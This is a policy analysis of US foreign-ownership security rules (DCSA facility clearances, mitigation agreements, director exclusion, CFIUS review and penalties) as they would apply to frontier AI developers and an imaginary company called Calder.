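Question 1 applies to each class of stock, so it can cover an investor who holds 2 percent of a company but 20 percent of one class. The company must also report investors from the same country, or from affiliated organizations, whose stakes together reach 5 percent, and must state each investor's voting rights separately from its share of the equity. It must say whether any large foreign institutional investor that holds shares through a nominee has tried, even unsuccessfully, to influence management appointments or strategy.

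Question 5 would produce the most paperwork for a frontier developer. It covers suppliers, resellers, technology-sharing agreements and visa sponsorships, so any developer that sponsors a foreign researcher's visa must answer yes. The instructions let a company with many small foreign dealings summarize them by country if they are unrelated to defense or nuclear work and bring in less than 5 percent of its gross income. But the company cannot summarize its dealings with foreign firms that provide information technology or other services that substantially aid its operations, so Calder would have to identify its Gulf landlord in full.

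The government estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average. Jones treats this as a minimum, since a company with real foreign ownership must attach its shareholder agreements, lists of owners and organization charts. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime. A truthful "yes" only starts a review, in which, as Jones reads the rule, the government decides whether the company is under foreign influence "to such a degree" that clearing it would be inconsistent with the national interest.

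The company must update the form when its answers change significantly, and frontier developers change owners more often than most defense contractors do. Each large fundraising round could bring a new investor over a threshold or give an existing investor new rights. A cleared company must also notify DCSA when it begins negotiating a merger or takeover with a foreign buyer, and submit a plan to limit the buyer's influence.

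### From a board resolution to a voting trust

An applicant found to be under FOCI cannot see classified information until DCSA accepts measures to mitigate it. A company that already holds a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates in good faith, but DCSA will invalidate the clearance if the company refuses acceptable measures.

If the problem is a loan, a contract or dependence on foreign customers, the company may be able to fix it by ending or rewriting the agreement, finding other customers, showing that it could survive without the foreign money, or separating the part of the business that does classified work. Foreign share ownership usually leads to one of five arrangements, which become stricter as the foreign owner's power grows.

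The mildest measure is a **board resolution**, which may be enough when the foreign investor has too few votes to elect a director and no other right to a seat. The board identifies the investor and its shares, certifies that the investor does not need classified information and can be kept away from it, and confirms every year that the resolution still works. The investor keeps its shares, votes and profits, and gives up only access to classified information, which it had no right to see.

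DCSA may use a **security control agreement** when the foreign investor can put someone on the board but does not effectively control the company. The investor keeps its seat, but at least one cleared American with no previous ties to the company or the investor must join the board as an outside director, and a permanent board committee oversees security. The agreement does not restrict which classified information the company can receive.

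A **special security agreement** is for companies that a foreign interest effectively owns or controls. The owner keeps board seats and a direct voice in running the business, but cannot hold a majority on the board. Of the five arrangements, only this one can restrict the company's own access to classified information, because the most sensitive categories require a further government decision.

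Under a **proxy agreement**, the foreign owner gives its voting rights to cleared American citizens whom the government has approved. Under a **voting trust**, it also transfers legal title to its shares. The proxy holders or trustees join the board and run the company independently, and the owner becomes little more than a beneficiary. The owner may keep a veto over a few fundamental decisions, such as selling most of the company's assets, merging it or filing for bankruptcy. The company must be viable as a business without its owner. In return, the company can compete for any classified contract. Jones points out that the arrangements that most restrict the foreign owner place the fewest limits on the company's classified work.

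Calder would probably get a security control agreement. On its own, the Gulf fund's 9 percent stake without a board seat would require only a board resolution. The Japanese group's right to appoint a director requires a stronger measure, though one vote in nine is well short of control. DCSA can combine measures, so it might add conditions on the data center or on Calder's foreign revenue.

Small changes in the investors' contracts could alter that result. If the Japanese group could veto the budget or dismiss the chief executive, DCSA might decide that the group effectively controlled Calder and demand a special security agreement, even if its stake stayed at 15 percent. The same could happen if the two investors, who together own 24 percent, agreed to vote together and the remaining shares were widely scattered. Calder's lawyers would need to examine the shareholder agreements at least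 as closely as the list of shareholders.

### National interest determinations and separation plans

A company under a special security agreement can see "proscribed information" only after the government makes a national interest determination, a finding that access is consistent with the country's security interests. Proscribed information includes everything classified Top Secret, material on secure communications, nuclear weapons data, intelligence that requires special handling, and information from "special access" programs, which have extra controls.

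DCSA makes the determination for Top Secret information and special access programs. For the other categories, the agency that controls the information must also agree: the Department of Energy for nuclear data, the NSA for secure communications, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for specially handled intelligence. Jones calculates that a case needing a second agency's agreement can take at least 60 days, because each agency has up to 30. The company does not need a new determination to renew the same contract, and it can start work on one category while it waits for a determination on another.

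Congress has exempted some companies whose owners are in close allied countries from needing a determination. Jones lists Britain, Canada and Australia, and adds that every parent company in the chain must qualify, so a British owner that held its shares through a company outside those countries would lose the exemption. Japan is not on the list, so if the Japanese group gained control of Calder, the company would probably need a determination for Top Secret work, the level of Anthropic's facility clearance. It would not need one under a security control agreement.

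DCSA can also require plans that separate the company from its foreign owner in daily operations. Every arrangement above a board resolution requires a technology control plan, with measures such as special badges, escorts and separate work areas for foreign employees and visitors. An electronic communications plan describes how the company will keep its networks apart from the owner's, and covers firewalls, remote administration and email servers. An affiliated operations plan covers services that the company and the owner provide to each other, from accounting to software. If the two have offices close together, DCSA uses a facilities location plan to help decide whether this is acceptable, though they generally cannot share an address.

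These plans fit a traditional defense subsidiary well. If a British arms manufacturer owns a factory in New Hampshire, DCSA wants to know whether engineers in Britain can log in to the factory's computers. Calder's Gulf data center is a harder case. The same government owns the landlord and the fund that holds 9 percent of Calder, and the landlord's staff control the building, the power supply and perhaps the network connections. But neither the fund nor the landlord is Calder's parent, and the computers in the Gulf hold no classified information. Once DCSA was assured that nobody could use the site to reach Calder's classified systems in the United States, section 117.11 would give it little reason to object to Calder keeping its commercial weights in the Gulf, where a foreign government could seize the machines.

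### Foreign money in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Frontier AI developers announce the size of each funding round and name some investors, but rarely disclose what each one paid or what rights it received. The table lists notable foreign stakes that the companies, their investors or the press had reported by early 2026. Later rounds will have changed the percentages.

| Developer | Foreign investor | Date and size | Votes or board rights |
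|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank (Japan) | About 11% in December 2025; a further $30 billion, announced in February 2026, was to raise it to about 13% | No board seat announced |
| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Joined the October 2024 round; stake unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | About $500 million of shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX, March 2024 | Nonvoting |
| Anthropic | GIC (Singapore) | Joined the September 2025 round and co-led the February 2026 round; stake unknown | Unknown |
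| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX | Qatar joined in September 2025 and both in February 2026; stakes unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX | Joined rounds in December 2024 and January 2026; stakes unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | $3 billion in the January 2026 round | Unknown |

SoftBank's stake is well above the form's 5 percent threshold. SoftBank appears to have limited influence over appointments, because OpenAI said when it restructured in October 2025 that its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. On those facts, a board resolution might be enough, though an unpublished veto or a large loan could change that.

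The sizes of some stakes are unknown, but funding totals limit how large they could be. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, so the investors in that round together bought just under 8 percent of the company. No single foreign participant is likely to have bought 5 percent of Anthropic in that round, though one could hold 5 percent of a class of its stock. MGX has invested in all three developers. An investor with information rights at several rivals might learn more about the industry than any one of them realized, and a review of one company's ownership could easily miss this.

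xAI's case changed in February 2026, when SpaceX acquired it. SpaceX already did classified work, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, said that its xAI shares had become SpaceX shares. Three billion dollars buys only a small part of a company as large as SpaceX, so the change may have weakened Humain's position while connecting it to a much more sensitive business.

Some investors' governments also provide computing power. OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. G42 is also a founding partner of the investor MGX. In November 2025, xAI and Humain announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. That month Anthropic chose Fluidstack, then a British company, for a $50 billion data center program whose first sites would be in Texas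 and New York. An American location would not exempt the Fluidstack contract from question 5. The companies have not published the terms that matter most for security, including who can enter the buildings and whether the most capable models' weights will be stored there.

Anthropic must have completed the form to get its facility clearance, and DCSA must have judged its foreign ties acceptable, with or without conditions. The government treats completed forms as controlled information and can refuse public records requests for them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic operates under a board resolution, a stricter agreement or neither.

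### Ownership checks without classified work

Congress began extending these checks beyond classified work in section 847 of the 2020 defense authorization act. The section covers Defense Department contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million, whether or not the company has a clearance. Companies must disclose their beneficial owners (the people or organizations that actually control the shares) and deal with any foreign influence for as long as the contract lasts.

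Putting the law into practice has taken years. The Department of Defense's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2024) instructed its own officials, but contractors also need a clause in their contracts. The department proposed one in the Federal Register on 7 May 2026. Bidders would submit Standard Form 328, and a contracting officer could not award a covered contract until DCSA's database listed the company as eligible. Under the 2024 instruction, DCSA has 25 working days to assess a company and recommend measures, and the defense office buying the product then decides whether to require them. The winning bidder would have to accept any required measures at award and put them in place within 90 days.

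The department estimates that the rule would affect 37,740 companies, about three times the number of facilities DCSA oversees in the contractor program. The estimate is rough because officials started with the 3,774 companies that win such contracts in an average year, then assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each company.

The comment period on the proposed rule closed on 6 July 2026. In May, Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) forecast a final rule later in the year. Congress may widen the law before companies have adjusted to it. Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes a Senate committee bill that would lower the threshold to $500,000. In July, the bill was awaiting a vote of the full Senate.

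The proposed test fits frontier developers better than section 117.11 does. A company without a clearance would be under FOCI if a foreign interest could direct its affairs in a way that might create "a risk or potential risk to national security" or compromise sensitive data, systems or processes. An official could reasonably apply those words to an investor with access to a leading model's weights, even if the model had never been used with classified information. The department also says that foreign adversaries have used ownership to obtain intellectual property and critical technologies from companies that do unclassified work.

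But a large exemption could leave the developers out. The rule would not apply to commercial products and services, which clearly include chatbot subscriptions, unless a senior official decided that a particular contract put national security at risk. The department has not yet named that official. CODSIA (2026), a council of defense industry associations, asked it to name one and to explain how companies will learn of the decision. The council also wants DCSA to expand its capacity and test the system before the rule takes effect.

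Whether the rule applies could also depend on the form of the contract. The Pentagon's 2025 deal with OpenAI was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement for prototypes that generally falls outside the purchasing regulation the department plans to amend. Officials could write similar ownership conditions into these agreements, but the new clause would not be included automatically. Where the rule did apply, the measures would end with the contract.

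### Dilution, nonvoting shares and a cleared subsidiary

A developer that wanted to avoid heavy restrictions could try to shrink a foreign investor's stake by selling new shares to Americans, but large stakes shrink slowly this way. To bring the Gulf fund's 9 percent stake below 5 percent, Calder would have to increase its share count by more than 80 percent, which would mean raising over $160 billion at its current value. The Japanese group would still own more than 8 percent and would keep its director unless the shareholder agreement said otherwise.

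Even if dilution succeeded, it would change only the answer to question 1. The fund's contracts, loans and vetoes would remain, and so would the data center. If the new shares went to another fund from the same Gulf state, Calder would have to count the two stakes together.

Nonvoting shares address the problem more directly because they remove an investor's usual means of choosing directors. Mubadala bought shares of this kind when it purchased FTX's stake in Anthropic. A company must still report a nonvoting stake that reaches 5 percent of its share class, but a board resolution will often be enough if the investor has no other rights. Developers should check for such rights, because detailed technical briefings could matter more to a foreign intelligence service than a vote on the auditors.

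Investors with nonvoting shares can also have influence because the company may need more money from them. Frontier developers spend heavily on computing power and often return to the same investors. A fund that might supply the next $10 billion can expect managers to listen to its views on where to build a data center. The form's definition of influence covers open and covert efforts to affect a company's decisions, so DCSA could take this dependence into account. But it would be hard to prove, and a security agreement can do little about it except require the company to find other sources of funds.

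A third option is to put government work in a separate subsidiary with cleared directors, staff and computers. OpenAI signed its 2025 Pentagon agreement through a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, whose clearance status is unknown. Such a subsidiary would still be subject to the ownership test, because DCSA examines every parent company up the chain. But DCSA would have only a small organization to separate from the foreign investors, and the rule accepts physical or organizational separation as one way to reduce foreign influence.

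This is probably the best of the three options for protecting classified information. Calder's parent company could keep its Japanese director and Gulf landlord while a few hundred people in Virginia did the classified work on separate networks. But it puts the barrier in the wrong place for model weights, because the original weights stay with the parent, which has the foreign investors.

A law that applied the ownership rules to weights would therefore have to cover the parent. Nonvoting shares and a security control agreement could still work for many minority investors, since a passive fund doesn't need to see the weights. The overseas data centers would be much harder to keep. If the facilities location plan protected weights as it now protects classified information, a developer generally could not store them at a site it shared with a controlling foreign owner or that owner's affiliates.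 Lawmakers would have to decide whether to apply the same rule to a landlord connected to a 9 percent shareholder. If they did, developers might have to run only their less capable models in the Gulf.

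## Which directors and officers must be cleared

Most directors of a cleared contractor don't need a security clearance, even though investors exercise much of their power through the board. DCSA clears the few people who run the company and its security, and the board formally bars its other members from classified information. This arrangement is harder to apply to frontier developers than to most contractors, because OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can choose directors, and a committee of the foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

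### The officers and the chair

Key management personnel are the people whose positions let them influence how a contractor is run. They always include the senior management official, the facility security officer and the insider threat official, the three posts Harrow Lane filled with two people. The term also covers any other official who holds a majority of the company's stock or can influence its management, even indirectly. Under section 117.7 of the eCFR, DCSA decides whether each of these other officials needs a clearance or the company may exclude them.

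The senior management official, usually the chief executive, cannot be a figurehead. This person must stay fully informed about the company's classified operations and use classified threat reports to make decisions. The facility security officer must complete training within six months of taking the job. One insider threat official can serve a whole group of companies, but each cleared company in the group must appoint them separately.

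The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), a manual for the officials who run the program, requires the chair of the board to have a clearance, which DCSA grants at the same level as the company's. The regulation does not mention the chair. If the bylaws rotate the position among the directors, everyone who could hold it needs a clearance, although the company can start classified work once the current chair has one. If a company has no chair, a majority of its directors need clearances, according to DCSA's *Small Business FCL Briefing* (2024).

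The rule differs for other kinds of organization. At a university, every board member who could stand in as chair needs a clearance. In a partnership, all the general partners normally need clearances. If they have handed management over completely to an executive committee, its members need clearances instead.

A company's leaders can change faster than the government can investigate them for clearances. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, appointed two interim replacements in succession and agreed to reinstate the original chief executive, all within five days. A cleared company could exclude a new chief executive from classified information during the clearance investigation, as long as a cleared employee could carry out the chief executive's security duties. It could not do this for a new facility security officer or insider threat official, because cleared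 people must always fill those posts.

### Excluding directors and parent companies

To exclude a director or officer from access to classified information, a company's board passes a formal resolution and the company sends DCSA a copy. The board must affirm that the named person does not need classified information, will not have it and can be effectively kept away from it. It must also affirm that the person's position would not allow them to "adversely affect" how the company performs classified contracts. The board can also exclude someone only from higher levels of classified information, so a director with a Secret clearance can serve a company cleared for Top Secret.

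The promise about influence is harder to keep than the promise about access. A director who never sees a classified document can still vote to cut the security budget or dismiss the chief executive. One excluded director has little power to do either alone, but excluded directors who made up a majority of the board could do both. The resolution names individuals and does not cover what they could do as a group.

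Calder, the imaginary developer with nine directors, might need to clear only two, the chair and the chief executive. The other seven could serve for years without learning what the company does for the military. If the director appointed by Calder's Japanese investor is not an American, the board would have to exclude that director from access to classified information.

A company can also exclude its parent, which the regulation defines as an entity that owns a majority of the company's voting securities. The parent's board bars the parent from classified information and gives the subsidiary full authority to act independently in safeguarding that information, and the subsidiary formally acknowledges the exclusion. If DCSA excludes the immediate parent, it also excludes every company further up the chain, except any that need clearances. A parent that needs a clearance because of its subsidiary's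 work must hold one at the subsidiary's level or higher.

The delegation covers only the protection of classified information, so it does not make the subsidiary independent in ordinary business decisions. The parent can still choose the subsidiary's directors, set its budget and sell it.

### Outside directors and proxy holders

Foreign ownership can change who sits on the board. A special security agreement is used when a foreign owner effectively controls the company, and a typical board under one has five to seven members. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* lists three outside directors, one or two cleared officers of the company, and one or two uncleared "inside directors" who represent the owner. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32, Volume 2* (2014) requires more outside directors than inside directors, and DCSA can require outside directors to form a majority of the whole board.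 A proxy agreement requires at least three proxy holders, who must be cleared Americans. They vote the owner's shares and choose the other directors.

Outside directors and proxy holders must live in the United States and hold clearances at the company's level. The rule against previous ties to the company or its owner also applies to proxy holders. The owner nominates the first proxy holders, but none can take office without DCSA's approval. When one leaves, the remaining proxy holders nominate a successor. Under DCSA's template *Proxy Agreement*, the owner can veto nominees without giving a reason. But if it vetoes three in a row, the third gets the seat with DCSA's approval unless the owner appeals for reasonable cause. The owner can dismiss a proxy holder only for gross negligence or willful misconduct, or, with DCSA's permission, for violating the agreement.

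These government-approved directors and the cleared officers on the board form a permanent government security committee. It oversees the company's protection of classified and export-controlled information and makes sure violations are investigated. The facility security officer works under the committee's authority, and management needs the chair's approval to replace that officer. DCSA meets the committee at least once a year. The chair sends DCSA an annual report, which must describe every failure to comply with the agreement, including accidental ones.

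Directors normally owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and official guidance has varied on how they should weigh the government's interests. The Defense Security Service (2009), as DCSA was then called, expected outside directors to "represent the national security interests of the United States". DCSA's later *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* instead has them act in the company's best interests, in a way consistent with national security. The proxy template sets the clearest priorities, under which proxy holders must put the US national interest first and serve the company and its shareholders where doing so does not conflict with it. They must also protect the owner's legitimate economic interests. The owner and company cover the proxy holders' legal costs unless they are grossly negligent or commit willful misconduct.

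The Defense Security Service acknowledged how demanding this is in *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018), warning that these boards must "serve multiple masters". A board of only national security experts might enforce the agreement to the letter while the business failed, and a board of business executives might make money but let secrets escape. The agency therefore planned to consider the board's mix of skills when approving nominees. It also planned to reject most nominees who already sat on more than three other boards, and to withdraw approval from directors who stopped doing the job, after giving them notice and a chance to respond.

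QinetiQ Inc., the American arm of the British defense company QinetiQ, is run this way. The American Conference Institute's conference program, *Polling & Hypothetical Scenarios*, lists Pamela Drew as one of its outside directors. Drew is also a proxy holder at Eutelsat America, a subsidiary of the French satellite operator Eutelsat. The same program lists Mary Griggs as an outside director of four companies, including Airbus U.S. Space & Defense. Each of the four therefore has a director who sits on three other boards, the most the agency said it would normally accept. If frontier developers also needed such directors, they would have to compete for them, and few candidates would also understand frontier AI.

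### Applying the rules to four developers

No foreign investor is publicly known to control OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or xAI, so none of these companies should need proxy holders. The ordinary rules on key managers would mostly determine which directors and officers must be cleared. The table applies those rules to the companies' known structures. It leaves out the facility security officer and insider threat official, whom every cleared company needs.

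| Developer | Likely to need a clearance | Could probably be excluded | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive and chair | Most other directors | The foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and chair, or a majority of directors if it has no chair | Other directors and the trustees | The trust's power to elect directors |
| Alphabet, through a government subsidiary | The subsidiary's chief executive and chair | Alphabet and its board | Google DeepMind's British chief executive |
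| xAI | Elon Musk | Most other directors | Musk's control of the company |

Anthropic's structure raises the question of whether a body that elects directors counts as a controlling party. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that can elect a majority of the board. The trust does not appear to own most of Anthropic's voting shares, so on a literal reading of the regulation it is not a parent. But after reading a company's governing documents, DCSA can require the exclusion of "other business organizations" as well as parents. It can also require a clearance for anyone, including a shareholder, who exercises management authority in practice.

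An American trust that only elects directors could therefore probably be excluded. This changes if a foreign interest has power over the trust, because the ownership rules count the ability to influence the election of even one director. A foreign trustee might raise a question about foreign influence even without seeing classified files. DCSA must have considered the trust before it cleared Anthropic, but the terms are not public.

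Even if the trustees were excluded, the directors they elected could still be involved in classified work. If Anthropic had no chair, it would have to clear a majority of its directors. Once the trust had elected a majority of the board, at least one of the directors it elected would need clearance, because any two majorities of the same board overlap.

**OpenAI's** arrangement is harder because its foundation does more than elect directors. Most of the foundation's directors also joined the board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release, and the committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's.

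The foundation could easily promise not to seek classified information, but it would find it harder to affirm that a committee able to halt a model's release could not adversely affect a classified contract that depended on the model. DCSA could clear the committee's members, or the foundation could give up the committee's power over models supplied for classified work. The second option would reduce oversight of some of the model's most dangerous uses, but it would fit better with the June 2026 presidential memorandum, which forbids suppliers from blocking military AI systems without the government's approval.

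**Alphabet** could place a clearance in Google Public Sector, the subsidiary Google created in 2022 for government customers. Cooley GO notes that some companies set up such subsidiaries and design them around the clearance rules from the start. Alphabet could then exclude itself and every company between it and the subsidiary. The exclusion would cover its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together control a majority of its votes but would have no need to see the subsidiary's classified work.

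Google DeepMind is a harder case because its staff build the Gemini models that the subsidiary would supply, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is British and based in London. Hassabis holds no office in the subsidiary, so DCSA might not count him among the subsidiary's key managers. If it did, he could not get an ordinary clearance, and a resolution would have to affirm that he could not harm the classified work. That would be more credible if cleared Americans at the subsidiary tested each model and decided when to install it, though they would still depend on DeepMind in London for new models.

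At **xAI**, Musk would be hard to exclude because he also controls its parent, SpaceX. A chief executive who serves as the senior management official needs a clearance, and so does a chair. If Musk gave up both posts, he could still decide who filled them, so a board could hardly affirm that he had no influence over classified contracts. His control would make it clear to the government whom to hold responsible. But if Musk lost his eligibility, the company would have to find another senior management official and persuade DCSA that Musk no longer directed the work, or risk its own clearance.

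### Overseeing work that most directors cannot see

Excluded directors remain responsible for the company as a whole. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors can breach their duty of loyalty by failing to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. Slawotsky (2024) argues that national security is one of these "mission critical" risks, partly because a company that endangers it could face prosecution. Courts usually defer to boards under the business judgment rule, but directors who breach this duty lose that protection, and the company cannot cover their losses.

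If courts accepted that argument, exclusion would not automatically put a director in breach. The duty is to make sure the company has a working system of oversight, and directors can generally rely in good faith on what a competent committee reports to them. The greater danger is that an excluded director will make a bad decision because they lack relevant facts that someone else has.

Executive Order 14409, for example, set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. Suppose Calder's next model does alarmingly well on it. The chair and chief executive may know the result, while the seven excluded directors know only that management wants to release the model. They cannot read the test report or ask an outside expert about it. The board is supposed to question the chief executive's plans, but almost all its members have less information than the chief executive does.

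Much of the evidence about a model's safety would remain open to the whole board. A developer's own tests for deception or dangerous biological knowledge are not normally classified, so the company can usually show the results to any director. Excluded directors would mostly lack information about government tests, the military's uses of the model and failures on classified networks. If the model behaved dangerously during a military operation, an excluded director might never find out, even if the version sold to the public had the same flaw.

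A cleared board committee is the most practical remedy. Its members could examine the classified evidence and give the other directors an unclassified recommendation, such as delaying a release. The government security committee is a model, but its job is to protect information, and its members include company officers. A safety committee would need independent directors who understood AI and could challenge those officers. The other directors would still have to trust the committee's judgment, because they could not check its reasons.

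Current rules might not let a company clear such a committee. Contractors must keep clearance requests to the minimum their contracts require, and DCSA could decide that directors do not need classified access just to supervise management. However, when a foreign-owned contractor cleared for Secret has a subsidiary cleared for Top Secret, the Department of Defense lets the contractor's outside directors obtain Top Secret clearances so that they can oversee the subsidiary. DCSA could apply the same reasoning to independent directors responsible for AI safety. Foreign directors would still be excluded, and an American director who failed the background check would have to leave the committee.

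Lawmakers might also want government-approved directors to oversee the protection of model weights. That would give officials influence over the boards of companies whose safety decisions they may dislike. In August 2026, a federal court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Officials could put similar pressure on a developer by refusing or withdrawing approval of a director, and the clearance process would let them keep some of their reasons secret. A law could reduce this risk by limiting officials to checking whether a nominee is eligible for a clearance and has any conflicts of interest, and by letting rejected nominees appeal to someone outside the agency.

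## Foreign investment review and national security agreements

If a frontier developer does no classified work, a foreign fund can buy part of it without dealing with DCSA. The fund may still have to deal with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that can set conditions on a foreign investment or ask the president to block it. The Treasury chairs the committee, whose members include the Defense, Commerce and Justice departments. CFIUS can protect unclassified technology, which the contractor program's ownership rules generally cannot. But it can review only transactions, and many foreign ties do not involve one.

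The president created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) in 1975. A 1988 law covered deals that could give foreigners control of an American business, and Congress extended coverage to some smaller investments in 2018, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2025). The 2018 change matters most for frontier developers, because their foreign investors usually buy small stakes.

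### Control, and the three rights that trigger review

CFIUS can review a deal in any industry if it could give a foreign person control of an American business. A "foreign person" can be a foreign individual, government, or company, or any entity one of them controls. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters at the company, whether or not the investor uses that power. Those matters include selling major assets, closing research facilities, hiring people with access to sensitive technology, and setting policy on confidential technical information.

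The regulation's examples show that an investor may need little stock to control a company. An investor with 7 percent of the votes has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts, and one with 9 percent has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders, such as blocking a voluntary bankruptcy.

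CFIUS can review a stake without control only if the company is a "TID U.S. business", one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain at least one of three rights, which FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* reproduces from the regulation:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone to the board
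- a say, beyond voting its shares, in substantive decisions about the critical technology, infrastructure or personal data

There is no minimum stake. In one official example, a 4 percent holding with a board observer is enough.

The Japanese group owns 15 percent of Calder, the imaginary developer, and appoints one of its nine directors, which probably does not give it control. If Calder is a TID business, though, the right to appoint a director would still allow CFIUS to review the stake. The Gulf fund owns 9 percent and has no board seat. CFIUS cannot review its stake if the fund also has no access to technical information and no say in decisions. A veto over firing the chief executive would give the fund control and make its stake reviewable.

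Whether Calder is a TID business is uncertain. The regulations define critical technologies mainly by reference to export control lists, and no entry on the Commerce Department's list specifically covers model weights. Calder's weights, its most valuable asset, may therefore not count as a critical technology, though Calder might still qualify because it makes something else on those lists.

A company can also qualify by holding certain identifiable personal data on more than one million people, including data about their health, location or financial distress, according to White & Case's *CFIUS FIRRMA Tool*. The one-million threshold does not apply to a company that tailors products to national security agencies. Private messages count only if a main purpose of the product is to let users communicate with other people, so conversations with a chatbot probably don't count. But a user who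 describes symptoms of depression to Calder's chatbot may be giving it health data, and a popular chatbot could easily collect such data from more than a million people. CFIUS might therefore gain power over Calder's minority investors because of what users tell the chatbot.

### Filings and deadlines

Most filings are voluntary, but eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires one in two situations, at least 30 days before the deal closes. The first is when a foreign investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the investor. A quarter of Calder would cost about $50 billion, so this rule will rarely apply to a sovereign fund investing in a frontier developer. The second situation is when the company makes critical technology that it would need a license to export to the investor. That rule has no minimum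 stake, but it depends on the same export lists.

Foreign investment rules exempt investors from the critical-technology filing if they hold their stake through a cleared company that operates under a security control agreement or a stricter FOCI arrangement. CFIUS can still review the deal.

CFIUS can fine parties that fail to make a required filing $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. It had not yet fined anyone for this when White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments* appeared, but it had found violations in deals with "springing rights", in which an investor pays first and receives its rights later. Investors had widely considered that arrangement acceptable, and it would suit a developer that needs cash quickly.

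The parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, another 15 days. If the committee refers the deal to the president, the president has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. Latham & Watkins estimates that a full notice takes three to six months, including preparation. Parties that run out of time often withdraw and refile the notice, which starts a new 45-day review.

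CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025 (140 declarations and 207 notices), according to *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. CFIUS investigated 114 of the notices. The committee says in its own annual report that it cleared 67 percent of all transactions in the first stage. That figure excludes the more than 120 days when lapses in government funding stopped the clock.

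Once CFIUS clears a deal, a "safe harbor" generally prevents the committee and the president from reviewing it again. If a deal within CFIUS's jurisdiction never went through review, the committee can review it at any time, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). In 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui International to sell Jupiter Systems, an American company it had already acquired. Officials also look for deals that nobody filed. That year they identified thousands of possible cases, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

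### What a national security agreement requires

If conditions could remove the risk a deal creates, CFIUS can negotiate a national security agreement with the parties or impose conditions on them. Recent agreements have limited which technical information an investor can receive, separated the investor's computer networks from the company's, and required certain facilities to stay in the United States. Some restrict communication between the investor and the company, or require approval for visits by foreign nationals. Others require the company to notify the government before moving its data and to give officials time to object.

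Agreements can also change who runs the company's security. CFIUS may require a government-approved security officer, director or board observer, as well as a security committee. It can also require a proxy agreement or a voting trust, the strictest arrangements in the contractor program. Independent monitors and auditors may check compliance, and the company normally has to report suspected violations.

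CFIUS could bar the Japanese group's director from Calder's technical briefings, keep the group's engineers off Calder's networks and away from its training code, and require the original weights to stay on American servers. But CFIUS can address only risks that arise from the transaction, so it could not use the deal to make Calder fix an unrelated flaw that let Chinese hackers in.

Enforcing these terms takes continuing work. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, about half as many as in 2024 and roughly one for every six agreements. The committee entered into 15 agreements to clear deals notified in 2025, about 7 percent of the notices. In 2023, about 15 percent of transactions required mitigation, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026).

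Current policy may make long-lasting protections harder to obtain. In February 2025, the Trump administration's America First Investment Policy called for replacing complex, open-ended agreements with "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time", as quoted in A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. Dechert reads that goal as applying to investors from foreign adversaries and notes that the use of mitigation was already falling before the administration took office. A deadline works well for selling a subsidiary, but model weights need protection for as long as the investor keeps its stake and the model remains valuable.

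### Penalties since 2018

CFIUS issued only two civil penalties between its creation and 2022, according to the Treasury Department's *CFIUS Enforcement*. It has since become more willing to fine companies. CFIUS now publishes a list of its penalties, usually without naming the companies. These are the four from 2024:

| Penalty | Violation |
|---|---|
| $60 million | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly |
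| $18 million | The parties to an acquisition failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary |
| $8.5 million | Majority shareholders removed a company's independent directors, leaving nobody to oversee its security agreement |
| $1.25 million | A party submitted five material misstatements, including forged documents and signatures |

T-Mobile had signed its agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. The company attributed the problem to technical faults that affected a few law enforcement requests, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024). The other penalties since 2018 ranged from $100,000 to $1 million.

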